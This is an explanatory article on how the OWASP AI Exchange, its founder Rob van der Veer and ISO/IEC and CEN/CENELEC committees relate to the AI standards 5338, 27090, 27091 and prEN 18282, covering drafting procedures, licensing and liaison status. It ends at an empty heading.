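# The OWASP AI Exchange and ISO/IEC standards for AI: 5338, 27090 and 27091

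## The Exchange, its founder and the committees that write the standards

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to the security and privacy of AI systems. Volunteers write it as a project of the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, and offer the text to the bodies that write formal standards. The main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write information technology standards together. Three ISO/IEC standards are linked to the Exchange or to its founder, Rob van der Veer. ISO/IEC 5338 adapts software life cycle processes to AI, 27090 covers attacks against AI systems, and 27091, which is still a draft, covers privacy. Some of these links are much stronger than others, and much of the public information about them comes from OWASP.

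### The Exchange

Van der Veer began the project in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it took its present name a year later to stress global collaboration. In March 2025 OWASP gave flagship status to both the Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. The latter publishes a collection of documents on generative AI, including a list of the most severe security risks of large language models. The Exchange is one continuous text that also covers older kinds of AI, including rule-based expert systems and linear regression.

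The AI Exchange covers threats to AI systems, not harm that AI systems might do. OWASP groups the threats by the route an attacker takes. Some attacks happen during development, such as planting false records in the training data (data poisoning). Others go through the model's normal input, such as prompt injection, where an attacker writes instructions that change how the model behaves. The rest target the running system in other ways, such as stealing what users type in. For each threat, the Exchange lists measures (controls) that prevent, detect or limit it. Other chapters cover governance, testing and privacy. OWASP leaves threats to ordinary IT assets, such as a user database, to the many existing guides, so an organisation needs a normal security programme as well as the Exchange.

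According to the project's home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, the guide ran to 383 pages in November 2026. In December 2025 OWASP still described it as "over 200 pages", so it has grown quickly, even if that earlier figure was already a little out of date.

The text is on GitHub, a site for shared editing of code and documents, where anyone can propose a change or report a problem. People must apply to join the authors' group, and the project screens them. Van der Veer leads the project with Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI and Behnaz Karimi of Accenture. Under the guidelines, contributors should not promote commercial tools and should disclose their affiliation when they cite their own work, presumably because several of them work for companies that sell AI security products. Contributors must also label any material use of AI in what they submit.

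In late November 2026 OWASP credited 83 people from 25 countries as contributors to the AI Exchange, though some of them may never have edited the guide. OWASP credits seventeen of the 83 with reviewing the draft security standard for the EU AI Act in the summer of 2026, and for twelve of them the review is the only contribution listed. OWASP therefore uses the project to organise people who read and criticise drafts, as well as to publish text that others may reuse.

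This fits the purpose stated in OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, which is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The charter's roadmap includes feeding version 1.0 into at least the AI Act standards and 27090, and OWASP has waived copyright in the text so that a committee can reuse it without asking. Elsewhere, though, OWASP describes the Exchange as "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security. The two statements are compatible if the second is about popularity, because practitioners can turn to the Exchange first even though OWASP has no power to issue an ISO/IEC standard. The home page also claims that the Exchange "shaped" 27090, but OWASP's word alone can't establish what the committee did with the text.

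### Rob van der Veer

Van der Veer is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, a software assurance company, where he set up the practices for AI and for security and privacy. According to the company's profile, *Rob van der Veer*, he has 34 years of experience in AI and nine in chief executive roles. He also co-founded OpenCRE, a catalogue that links common requirements across security standards. OWASP names the fragmentation of these standards as one of the problems the Exchange exists to fix, so he has worked on that problem outside the Exchange too.

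His employer, Software Improvement Group, donated the Exchange's initial framework of AI threats and controls, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*. A wider group then extended it.

OWASP calls him the lead author of 5338, and Software Improvement Group calls him the leader of the writing group. OWASP describes him as a working group member for 27090 and 27091, while his employer calls him an "expert member and author". In Europe he is co-editor of prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the AI Act ("pr" marks a draft European standard). OWASP adds that the EU member states elected him to that post. This is probably loose wording, since the members of the European standards bodies are not governments but national standards organisations, some of them from outside the EU.

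All of these descriptions come from OWASP, where he leads the project, or from the company that employs him. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but they are hard to check because ISO and IEC standards name the responsible committee but not the individuals who wrote them. The descriptions also differ in wording, and neither "member" nor "author" shows how much he contributed. A member of a working group may have drafted whole clauses or only sent in a few comments.

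### JTC 1, its subcommittees and the national bodies

ISO and IEC work jointly on information technology through a committee called JTC 1, which is divided into subcommittees. SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence, wrote 5338. SC 27, the subcommittee for information security and privacy, is responsible for 27090 and 27091. SC 27 is much older than the current wave of AI. ISO says it was created in 1989, while the history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives 1990.

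Germany's standards organisation, DIN, runs SC 27's secretariat. DIN's overview, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 "Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection"*, lists five working groups, which do the drafting. WG 4, "Security controls and services", wrote 27090. WG 5, "Identity management and privacy technologies", is writing 27091, so an expert who wants to work on both standards has to take part in both groups.

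SC 27 and SC 42 have a formal two-way liaison, so each can read the other's documents. This contact seems to have had some effect on 27090, which draws on 5338 for its treatment of the AI life cycle, as *ISO/IEC 27090* notes on ISO27001security, an independent website that tracks the 27000 series of standards. Van der Veer's earlier work could therefore influence 27090 through 5338, independently of the Exchange.

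Countries take part through national bodies, with one per country in ISO and one in IEC. DIN is Germany's member of ISO and BSI is the United Kingdom's. A national body nominates experts to the working groups and gathers comments at home. The experts sit in the working groups as individuals and can argue for whatever they think is right, but the national body casts the country's vote when a draft goes to ballot.

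Much of this work happens in national committees that mirror the international ones. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) names a German committee with the same title as WG 4, and DIN has a matching one for WG 5. People outside these committees can also comment. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27091 Cybersecurity and Privacy*, for example, is a public comment form for the privacy standard, set up at the proposal stage.

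The foreword that ISO and IEC print in their standards, for instance in ISO/IEC's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025), says that governmental and non-governmental organisations "in liaison" take part alongside national bodies. Liaison lets an outside organisation join the work without a vote. ISO lists OWASP as a category C liaison for SC 27, which means liaison at the level of a working group.

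JTC 21 is separate from JTC 1, despite the similar name. It is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and it writes the standards that support the EU AI Act. Van der Veer is a co-editor in its WG 5, which is unrelated to WG 5 of SC 27. A contribution to JTC 21 is not a contribution to an ISO/IEC standard, even where the subject is the same and some of the same people attend both. OWASP often mentions the two together, so checking its claims requires first working out which committee each one refers to.

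### From proposal to publication

The procedure comes from the ISO/IEC Directives, whose first part covers working groups, liaison and the development of standards. A revised edition took effect on 5 October 2026. According to ISO27001security, most of the changes concern the internal management of committees and projects, and the ballots on 27090 took place under the older rules.

A standard starts as a proposal. It goes ahead if the countries that participate actively in the subcommittee vote to take it up and enough of them promise experts to do the work. The working group then writes a working draft, and the experts settle differences over the wording by discussion, without a formal national vote. Outside text is most likely to be adopted at this stage, because someone has to supply the first version of each clause and a good existing paragraph saves everyone time.

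When the working group is reasonably satisfied, the subcommittee circulates a committee draft (CD). National bodies send comments, the working group reviews them, and the subcommittee may issue further drafts until it reaches consensus. The text then becomes a draft international standard (DIS) and goes to all national bodies for a ballot, including those that have followed the work little or not at all. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, according to Genorma's *Standards search*, a catalogue of standards projects. During this period, national bodies can also consult the public in their own countries. Germany's consultation on the privacy standard ran until 25 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025).

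A DIS needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). If 40 bodies vote, at least 30 must approve. Two-thirds of the votes cast by the subcommittee's participating members must also be in favour.

After a successful DIS ballot, the working group deals with the remaining comments and prepares a final draft international standard (FDIS). National bodies then have eight weeks to vote on it, with the same threshold. It is too late to rewrite the text at this stage, so they are in effect deciding yes or no. If the vote passes, the standard is published.

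ISO gives each project a code for the stage it has reached, so outsiders can follow a draft without access to the committee's documents. Codes beginning with 40 belong to the DIS stage, 50 to the FDIS stage and 60 to publication. In July 2026 ISO listed 27091 at 40.99, meaning that the DIS had been approved to go forward as an FDIS. Serbia's national body, ISS, recorded the next step, 50.00, on 13 July in its *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*. That code means that the final text has arrived or the FDIS has been registered, but not that the final vote has begun.

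There is no sign that 27091 has been published since. In late November 2026, ISO27001security's *Search Results* still listed it as a draft and 27090 as published. The codes show when a text moved and which committee moved it, but not who supplied the words, so they can't be used to tell whether any came from the Exchange.

### Guidance and requirements

Some standards approved by this route contain requirements, normally worded with "shall", and an auditor can check an organisation against them one by one. Others offer only guidance, normally worded with "should", which a reader may adapt or ignore, so an organisation cannot pass or fail them.

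ISO/IEC 27701, on managing personal data, is a useful contrast because it comes from the same subcommittee as 27090 and 27091. It "specifies requirements" for a privacy information management system and also gives guidance on the controls, according to the scope quoted in Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 27701.2*. An organisation can get a certificate for such a system, as the certification company DNV notes in *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* (2025).

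Both 27090 and 27091 are guidance, and neither gives a certifier a list of requirements to test against. According to its scope, reproduced in ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), 27090 provides information to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats. The draft of 27091 offers guidance on privacy risks. Text from the Exchange that reached 27090 would have the approval of the national bodies and many more readers, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. The European work has higher stakes, because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally accepted for the AI Act is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the law.

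| Standard | Committee | Status in late November 2026 | Link to the Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338, AI life cycle | JTC 1/SC 42 | Published December 2023 | Through van der Veer, who led the writing by OWASP's and his employer's account. ISO lists no OWASP liaison with SC 42. |
| ISO/IEC 27090, AI security | JTC 1/SC 27/WG 4 | Published 14 October 2026 | OWASP has a category C liaison with WG 4 and says the Exchange shaped the text. Van der Veer is a working group member, by OWASP's account. |
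| ISO/IEC 27091, AI privacy | JTC 1/SC 27/WG 5 | Final draft registered 13 July 2026; no sign of publication | Van der Veer is a working group member, by OWASP's account. ISO lists no OWASP liaison with WG 5. |

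## ISO/IEC 5338: extending software life cycle processes to AI

ISO/IEC 5338 is the earliest of the three standards and covers many topics besides security. It divides the work on an AI system, from the first idea to retirement, into processes such as verification and maintenance. Most of these processes come from two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems in general. SC 42 extended these standards because an AI system usually contains ordinary code and databases as well as a model.

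### The case for a standard

Van der Veer (2024), in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, supported 5338 by arguing that AI often lacks the basics of software engineering. He wrote that the systems data scientists build in the lab are hard to maintain, undocumented and insecure, with "zero test code". His evidence is *Through the SIG Looking Glass* (2023), a benchmark from his employer, Software Improvement Group. He wrote its chapter on AI with Asma Oualmakran.

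The company had measured more than 12,000 of its clients' enterprise systems over 14 years. It identified the AI systems by their technology, such as the R language or the TensorFlow library, and by their documentation. This "AI/big data" group includes statistical analysis as well as machine learning. These systems averaged 2.7 stars for maintainability, compared with a market average of 3.0, and 73% scored below the benchmark average. In a typical system in the group, 1.5% of the code was test code, compared with 43% across the benchmark.

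Van der Veer and Oualmakran trace this to the way data scientists work. An experiment only has to succeed once, so they have little reason to tidy the code afterwards, and without tests, any change might break something without anyone noticing. Many teams check only how accurate the finished model is. Suppose a model predicts drink sales from the weather and is right 80% of the time, but a bug sets every temperature to zero. The model might reach 95% without the bug, but a test of overall accuracy may never reveal the problem.

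The figures support the part of van der Veer's case about maintainability and testing. They don't cover security, privacy or documentation, so his points about those presumably rest on his own experience. The chapter also doesn't give the number of AI systems. The company has an interest in the result, since it sells software measurement and, according to van der Veer (2024) in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard*, uses 5338 in assessments and coaching. Still, the sample would have to be very skewed to produce a gap of 1.5% against 43%.

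Software Improvement Group (2026) has since reported that 72% of AI systems fall below its recommended maintainability rating. A recommended rating and an average are different thresholds, so comparing the two percentages can't show whether AI code has improved.

The proposal for 5338 is about two years older than the benchmark, so the benchmark can't be the reason the project began. The proposal's text, on BSI's public comment page *Information technology*, focuses more on misunderstandings between AI developers and users. A shared life cycle could help them agree on what a system should do and when a project is finished. The proposal mentions quality, cost and delivery, but not missing tests or weak security.

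### What sets AI apart

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) lists eight properties that distinguish the life cycle of AI from that of traditional systems:

- **Measurable potential decay.** A model can get worse as the world changes. Its inputs may shift away from the training data (data drift), or the right answer for a given input may change (concept drift). Both can be measured by checking inputs and outputs.
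- **Potential autonomy.** AI can take over decisions from people, so fairness, safety, security and privacy need more attention, especially where the system could do harm.
- **Iterative requirements.** Developers often refine what the system should do by building prototypes, and new situations in use can change the requirements again.
- **Probabilistic output.** A machine learning model will sometimes be wrong, and formal testing can't guarantee otherwise.
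- **Reliance on data.** The model learns its behaviour from data, so poor or unrepresentative data lead to a poor model.
- **Reliance on knowledge.** A heuristic model, which people build from rules or other expert knowledge, is only as good as that knowledge.
- **Novelty.** Organisations may lack the necessary skills, and enthusiasm for AI can hide its risks.
- **Incomprehensibility.** Nobody programs the model's behaviour directly, so it can be hard to predict or explain.

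Some of these differences are a matter of degree. Many ordinary software teams also revise their requirements as they go, so the contrast with "fixed, well-defined requirements" is exaggerated. Decay and reliance on data are more distinctive, and they are the reason for two of the three processes SC 42 added.

### Generic, modified and AI-specific processes

SC 42 sorted the processes by how much AI changes them. A generic process is identical to the one in 12207 and 15288. In a modified process, SC 42 changed, added or removed some elements. An AI-specific process has no direct basis in either standard. *Introduction of AI system life cycle processes* (Cheng, 2023) counts 33 processes, of which seven are generic, 23 are modified and three are AI-specific. The proposal suggested using a collection of more than 130 AI use cases to classify the processes.

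The 33 processes fall into four groups. The agreement group consists of acquisition and supply. Acquisition now includes buying data, which raises questions about cost, continuity and legal rights. Defining an acceptable dataset in a contract is also very hard. A supplier should consider running a proof of concept before deployment and monitoring the system afterwards, in case its performance varies with the data.

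Six organisational processes cover the company running the project. Infrastructure management and life cycle model management are unchanged. The standard adds advice on AI to the other four, such as checking whether staff have the skills for new roles like data scientist, and documenting experiments so that nobody repeats them by accident.

The eight technical management processes include planning, risk management and measurement. Project plans need some slack, because a good model may take many rounds of experiments. According to wording quoted by BIS, India's national standards body, an organisation must also consider special measurements for safety-related AI, such as the probability of an erroneous output.

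The remaining 17 processes are technical and run from business analysis to disposal. All three AI-specific processes are in this group. Model training does not have its own process because, as Van der Veer explains, model engineering fits into the existing implementation process.

### Knowledge acquisition, data engineering and continuous validation

Knowledge acquisition means finding and refining knowledge and putting it into a form that a system can use. By the end of this process, the organisation should have identified and stored the knowledge it needs, with a record of where it came from. The process matters most for heuristic models, such as a set of rules written with a doctor. Machine learning needs it too, because someone has to understand the setting well enough to choose the right data.

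AI data engineering covers the collection and preparation of data for training and testing. It also includes keeping records that make the data traceable, complying with the law on personal information and retiring data on time. Van der Veer notes that engineers who build models often work with real and sensitive data, whereas ordinary software developers can use anonymous test data. The development environment therefore needs more protection than usual.

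Continuous validation checks the model after deployment. The example life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms and concepts, limits this stage to systems that keep learning in use. SC 42 dropped that restriction in 5338 because a model that never changes can still be affected by drift or a technical fault.

Van der Veer's 2024 diagram of 5338 marks only knowledge acquisition as a new process, but Cheng counts three. The published text supports Cheng's count. It has 33 process clauses, and all but Cheng's three match the 30 processes of 15288, which includes validation but not continuous validation. The diagram may be missing a label.

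### A fraud model that drifts

Suppose a bank trains a model to flag fraudulent card payments, using data mostly from purchases in shops. Two years later, its customers buy mainly through phone apps, in smaller amounts and later at night. The inputs no longer resemble the training data, which is called data drift. If thieves also change their methods, so that the kinds of payments that used to be harmless are now often fraudulent, there is concept drift as well.

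The bank should notice this through continuous validation, which compares current payments with the training data and checks the model's past decisions against confirmed cases of fraud. Comparing payments gives the earlier warning, because customers may take weeks to report a theft. Under 5338, "substantial" deviations call for retraining or continuous learning. If the model used to catch 80 of every 100 frauds and now catches 60, the bank has to judge whether that drop is substantial.

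It should first rule out a technical fault. If a broken data feed reports every amount in the wrong currency, the inputs will also seem to have drifted, and retraining would only fit the model to the incorrect amounts.

If the drift is real, the bank retrains the model as part of maintenance. It goes back to AI data engineering to collect recent payments and label the fraudulent ones. It can then update the existing model with the new data or retrain it in full. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter on AI systems that process personal data, gives these as the two common strategies. An update may be quicker, but the bank would need to check that the model still catches the older kinds of fraud.

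The next step is verification, in which the bank tests the new model on payments not used for training. If the model fails, the bank returns to design and development. If it passes, the bank deploys it through the transition process and continuous validation starts again.

### Conformance and related standards

Unlike 27090 and 27091, 5338 contains requirements. An organisation conforms if it carries out all the processes, activities and tasks. It can omit any that are not relevant to its system, but it must justify and document each omission. The conformance rules of 12207 and 15288 also apply.

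Much of the advice on AI is not binding, though. For supply, project planning and several other modified processes, 5338 adds no tasks and only lists points that organisations "should consider". A company could therefore conform while giving little weight to some of the AI-specific advice. Van der Veer describes 5338 as a way to structure and improve engineering work "rather than as a standalone certification framework".

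Three other SC 42 standards are closely related to ISO/IEC 5338. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms and the stages of the life cycle, from inception to retirement. ISO/IEC 23053 describes AI systems that use machine learning. SC 42 drew on both for the AI-specific processes in 5338. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system, the policies and responsibilities through which an organisation governs its AI. 5338 gives more detail on the life cycle processes that 42001 discusses, so a company could use 42001 for governance and 5338 for engineering.

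Because 27090 uses the life cycle from 5338, a reader can relate a security threat to the stage where it arises, such as the collection of training data.

### Bought models and agents

Many companies now build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company. 5338 allows for this in principle, since different organisations can own different stages of the life cycle, and one of them may supply the model. The standard fits less well in practice, because a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the training data or retrain the model. It would have to document why it omits the tasks that depend on doing so.

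Continuous validation is still useful to such a company, perhaps more so, because the supplier can change the model without much notice. But the company will often respond to a problem by rewriting its instructions to the model or switching to another model, rather than by retraining.

Agents, which use a model to plan and carry out actions with other software, are a harder case because their behaviour also depends on their tools and permissions. The general advice to take more care with autonomous systems applies to them, but it does not cover which permissions a developer should grant. This gap is partly due to timing. In December 2023, when 5338 came out, the working group responsible still listed generative AI applications as a "study item", according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *International standards portfolio to enable AI applications* (2023).

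Published criticism of 5338 is scarce. The most detailed example is a set of 30 comments from one reader, which BIS published with its replies when it considered adopting the standard in India. None deals with foundation models or agents. In the closest one, the reader asked for the text on drift to mention rebuilding a model as well as retraining it, and BIS replied that retraining seemed to cover this. That is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but replacing one supplier's model with another's is not normally called retraining.

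The reader also objected that people can't use 5338 without 12207 and 15288. BIS disagreed and made no change. The reader has the stronger argument, because for many processes 5338 simply refers to the activities and tasks in the older standards. Another complaint was that 5338 lists things to do after stating that it adds no tasks to a process. BIS answered that the text was acceptable because 5338 defines these points as guidance, but left the matter open for discussion.

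### Who wrote 5338, and when

Van der Veer calls himself the lead author of 5338, which, like other ISO/IEC standards, names no authors. The public records of the committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, list a different person as editor, Yuchang Cheng of Fujitsu, whose count of the processes appears above. In the presentation *AI国際標準化の不思議*, Sugimura, Japan's representative on SC 42, lists Cheng as project leader in 2022, as does a list from the Cabinet Office of Japan in late 2023.

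The two descriptions are compatible because an editor is responsible for the draft as a document, but another expert may write much of it. The working group's list of officers includes no lead author, so these records don't show how much of 5338 van der Veer wrote.

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 2021) reported that the proposal for 5338 was already under discussion. The proposal sets out the three types of process. According to Sugimura, the comment period on the committee draft had closed by 11 March 2022. Seven months later, in October 2022, Van der Veer began the project that became the Exchange.

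The Exchange therefore can't have supplied the basic design of 5338. Some of its wording could have entered the standard before the final draft went to a vote in September 2023, but there is no public sign of this, and ISO lists no OWASP liaison with SC 42. It is easier to imagine that 5338 influenced the Exchange. By February 2024 the Exchange had a control called "CONTINUOUSVALIDATION", which is also the name of a process in 5338. This is weak evidence, though, because 22989 had already used the term in 2022.

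## How open text enters a formal standard

A standards body can copy text from the Exchange without asking OWASP, but a committee member first has to propose it. Everyone who handles the text after that can change or reject it. A reader of the finished standard may be unable to tell where a sentence came from.

### The licence

OWASP publishes the Exchange under CC0, a public-domain dedication. Its charter allows anyone to use any part "freely, without attribution", though OWASP would like a credit or a link where possible.

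These terms suit ISO and IEC, which hold the copyright in their standards and sell them. A share-alike licence would have been a problem. In 2013 and 2014 OWASP had an "ISO Project", meant to improve ISO's standards on application security and secure coding, which used the share-alike licence CC BY-SA 3.0. Anyone who builds on text under that licence must credit the source and release the result under the same or a similar licence. ISO would have needed separate permission from OWASP to include the project's text in a standard and keep its usual copyright terms. The problem may never have come up in practice, because much of the project's page is still an unfilled template.

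The drawback of CC0 is that free text can end up in a document that people have to buy. SC 27 has to make a special request for ISO to give a document away, as it did for one technical report in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024). The original text stays free on OWASP's website, but the committee doesn't have to say what it copied, so the public loses the link between the two texts. OWASP also has no legal means of objecting if a committee rewrites a passage badly.

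### From a GitHub edit to a published clause

One contributor to the Exchange, João Gomes Marques of Flow Traders, added a clause on tamper-evident logging, which means keeping records of a system's activity so that any later alteration can be detected. Suppose someone wanted the same clause in an ISO/IEC standard.

A clause starts as a proposed edit on GitHub, which the Exchange's leaders and authors can accept, rewrite or reject. OWASP asks contributors to write so that people who aren't experts in AI security can understand the topic, so an accepted clause is likely to read as an explanation rather than a rule.

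The Exchange has no access of its own to the working group, so an expert nominated by a national body or the representative of an organisation in liaison has to take its text there. A national body can decline to nominate a particular expert, and SC 27 decides which outside organisations get liaison status.

In the working group, any expert can argue against the clause. One might point out that ISO/IEC 27002, the general catalogue of information security controls, already covers logging. Another might want to keep the idea but drop the example. The group has to reach consensus, so it will probably reject a clause that only its sponsor supports.

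If the group agrees, the project editor writes the clause into the next draft. The editor of 27090 in October 2024 was Milan Patel from the United Kingdom, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27. Working groups recommend editors, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) did at its Nuremberg meeting, and the subcommittee approves them. The editor has to reword any explanation as guidance or as a requirement, using the same terms as the rest of the document, so even a clause the group welcomes may lose most of its original wording.

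National bodies then comment on the drafts and can ask the working group to remove the clause. The working group decides how to deal with each comment. ISO's own editors also make changes. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) records that an ISO editor split one sentence and deleted another in the scope of a standard on random bit generators. The working group's experts accepted both changes and moved the deleted sentence to a later clause.

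In the final ballots, national bodies vote on the whole text. A country can vote against a standard because of one clause, but it can't vote on that clause alone, and an organisation in liaison has no vote. If the standard passes, ISO and IEC publish it under their own copyright. The Exchange could rewrite its version of the clause on logging the next day, but the clause in the standard stays as it is until SC 27 revises or amends the standard, which can take a long time. In October 2024, SC 27 confirmed several standards from 2013 for another five years.

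### OWASP's liaison with ISO

ISO has three categories of liaison for outside organisations. Category A organisations contribute to the work of a whole committee or subcommittee. Category B organisations only want to be kept informed. Category C organisations contribute technically to a single working group and take an active part in it.

OWASP has one ISO liaison, in category C, with WG 4 of SC 27. In June 2026, ISO listed 39 organisations in this category for SC 27, including OWASP, the OECD and the European Data Protection Board. It listed another 27 in category A, including the Cloud Security Alliance and Mastercard.

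Category C status can still give an organisation a lot of influence. OASIS, a consortium that writes open technical standards, has this status. Its experts served as lead editor and one of the co-editors of ISO/IEC 27561, a privacy engineering standard, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 thanked them by name in April 2024. OWASP's liaison could in principle lead to a similar role.

ISO's listing doesn't say when OWASP got its liaison. OWASP is not among the liaisons that SC 27 approved at its meetings in April and October 2024. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board in May 2024 that its involvement in 27090 had so far depended entirely on him, as a Dutch representative in the European working group that liaised with ISO. OWASP's representative has since attended a WG 4 meeting in Nuremberg, presumably in March 2026, when WG 3 met there. OWASP therefore most likely got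 its liaison between late 2024 and early 2026, although SC 27 could have approved one before April 2024 that OWASP did not use for AI.

If the later date is right, the liaison came too late to shape much of 27090. In October 2024, SC 27 expected the text to reach the DIS stage that December, so most of the drafting was over. Any Exchange wording in the earlier drafts would probably have come through national experts, including van der Veer, or through the European group.

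OWASP now has a separate team for this work. According to *OWASP's ISO Liaison Working Group*, the team's purpose is to connect OWASP's practical security guidance with ISO's standards. Its chair, Matt Houseman, is also the liaison representative to WG 4, the group that wrote 27090. At a conference session in Vienna in June 2026, OWASP (2026) presented the team's work on ISO/IEC 27034, a standard on application security, and on 27002. OWASP also says Houseman has been nominated to edit a preliminary project on the market for application security. None of this is specific to AI, and OWASP seems to use its seat in WG 4 mainly for other standards.

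### The European route

The European route is better documented because van der Veer reported on it to OWASP's board on a public mailing list. He represented the Netherlands in WG 5 of JTC 21, the group writing the security standard for the AI Act, and contributed text from the Exchange. Some participants asked about OWASP's status and, according to van der Veer, did not always take it seriously because it was not an official standards organisation.

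OWASP applied to CEN and CENELEC for a liaison in January 2024, and the member countries approved it after six weeks. OWASP had signed the agreement by the end of May but was still waiting at the start of July for confirmation that the signature had arrived. The liaison cost about $700 a year per working group and allowed OWASP to read the group's documents, contribute text and join its meetings. Rob van der Veer could also bring colleagues or send one in his place. He expected the group to stop seeing the text as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

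In slides from February 2024, van der Veer described the Exchange's content as "adopted verbatim" by JTC 21 for the AI Act. A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025), he told the board that OWASP had contributed the Exchange's security framework to both 27090 and the AI Act standard. He also said that WG 5 had approved the European text and that the European Commission and EU countries had begun a consultation on it on 7 February 2025.

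The formal enquiry, in which the national members of CEN and CENELEC comment on a draft, was separate from that consultation. According to *CEN/CENELEC's Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for prEN 18282, the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, after a due date in August 2025. The entry lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

The draft, *CEN/CENELEC's Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets requirements for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A provider has to identify the vulnerabilities and threats relevant to its system, choose measures against them, test the system and document the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Like the Exchange, the draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards.

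The main structure of the European draft, prEN 18282, comes from Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The article refers to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The draft's clause on measures takes these five problems in the same order and divides each one under the same five verbs. In February 2024 the Exchange instead sorted threats by the attacker's route, and controls into groups such as governance, data science and limiting the amount of data. The draft also uses "control" more narrowly than the Exchange, only for measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack.

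An annex of recommended organisational controls matches the Exchange more closely. It has three headings: an AI management system, good software engineering in AI development, and the inclusion of AI in the management of information security. The Exchange already had a control for each in February 2024, called AIPROGRAM, DEVPROGRAM and SECPROGRAM. Van der Veer had also pressed the second subject when he argued for 5338. Some of the Exchange's material may therefore have survived in the annex, but all three controls are common advice, and the annex is not binding.

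Wording from the Exchange could also have reached the European draft, prEN 18282, indirectly through 27090, since CEN and CENELEC adapted their definition of data poisoning from the DIS of 27090. OWASP does not appear in the foreword or introduction of prEN 18282, but CC0 text requires no attribution, so its absence doesn't show whether the draft used text from the Exchange.

The statement about verbatim adoption may well have been true of a working draft in early 2024, but it does not fit the 2026 draft as a whole, which has a different structure. The 2026 draft could still contain individual sentences from the Exchange, and anyone who buys it can compare it with the Exchange's public edit history.

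OWASP could also comment on the draft, and Violeta Klein led the review by Exchange contributors in the summer of 2026. This was an unusual position for OWASP, since the project's leader was co-editor of the draft.

### CycloneDX: a specification adopted whole

OWASP has used a different route for CycloneDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. Ecma International, an industry standards body, published the specification as the standard ECMA-424 in 2024. Ecma was also on the agenda when OWASP's board discussed its European liaisons, according to *OWASP's June 2024 Videoconference* (2024).

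The CycloneDX standard clearly comes from OWASP's specification, because the two have the same name and content. A committee almost has to adopt a data format whole, since programs can't exchange files if the committee keeps half the fields and renames the rest. With security guidance, a working group can take one useful paragraph from the Exchange and ignore the next. This makes the text easier to adopt, but it also makes its source harder to trace.

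### Advantages and objections

The main argument for taking text from the Exchange is its writers' practical experience. Van der Veer wrote that CEN and CENELEC needed outside experts for the difficult subject of AI security. In 2025 he proposed telling the press that OWASP's practitioners keep standards from being "made in an ivory tower". This is partly a slogan, since companies already send experts to these committees, and the editor of 5338 works for Fujitsu. A stronger argument is that the Exchange is open to people whose employers would never pay for them to attend committee meetings. They can correct a paragraph in an evening, before any committee sees it.

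However, wide access doesn't guarantee good review, because a public page can have many readers but few who check its technical claims. Committee experts may know less about a new attack, but they have to settle objections before the text moves on. The two kinds of review work best together, when the Exchange supplies a tested first draft and the committee looks for what its contributors missed.

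One objection is that the arrangement depends too much on van der Veer. He raised this himself in 2024 as a reason for the European liaison. In July 2024 the board decided to set up a project to coordinate OWASP's links with standards bodies. Van der Veer asked to stay out of it to concentrate on the working groups and the Exchange, and he recruited two candidates for it. The 2026 review suggests that more people now take part, but his departure would still leave a large gap in both the Exchange and the European work.

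Van der Veer's employer and the AI security companies whose staff contribute also have commercial interests, and they are not the only ones. The reviewers of prEN 18282 include staff of OpenAI and of two banks, UBS and BNP Paribas. Banks have a direct interest because the AI Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Many committee experts have commercial interests too, but the Exchange is in one respect more open than a committee, because anyone can see on GitHub who proposed a change. OWASP also has an interest. Van der Veer told the board that the European work was "great exposure for OWASP", which is a reason to be careful with OWASP's accounts of its success.

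The committees' drafts are a more serious problem because ISO requires a user account to read SC 27's working documents. The public can see what went into the Exchange but not what happened to that text afterwards. Public consultations help, but they come late and show only the current draft. A committee could solve much of this problem by naming its outside sources in a bibliography, even where the licence doesn't require it.

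More than two years passed between the claim of verbatim adoption and the enquiry on prEN 18282. In that time, contributors added material on AI agents to the Exchange, including a way to hold back irreversible actions until someone has checked them. The European draft's subclause on threats to generative AI starts on page 35, and the next clause starts on page 36. Data poisoning and model poisoning together get about five pages. Letting every country comment takes time, and companies need a legal text that doesn't change every week. But a company that builds agents would be unwise to rely on the standard alone.

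### MOSAIC

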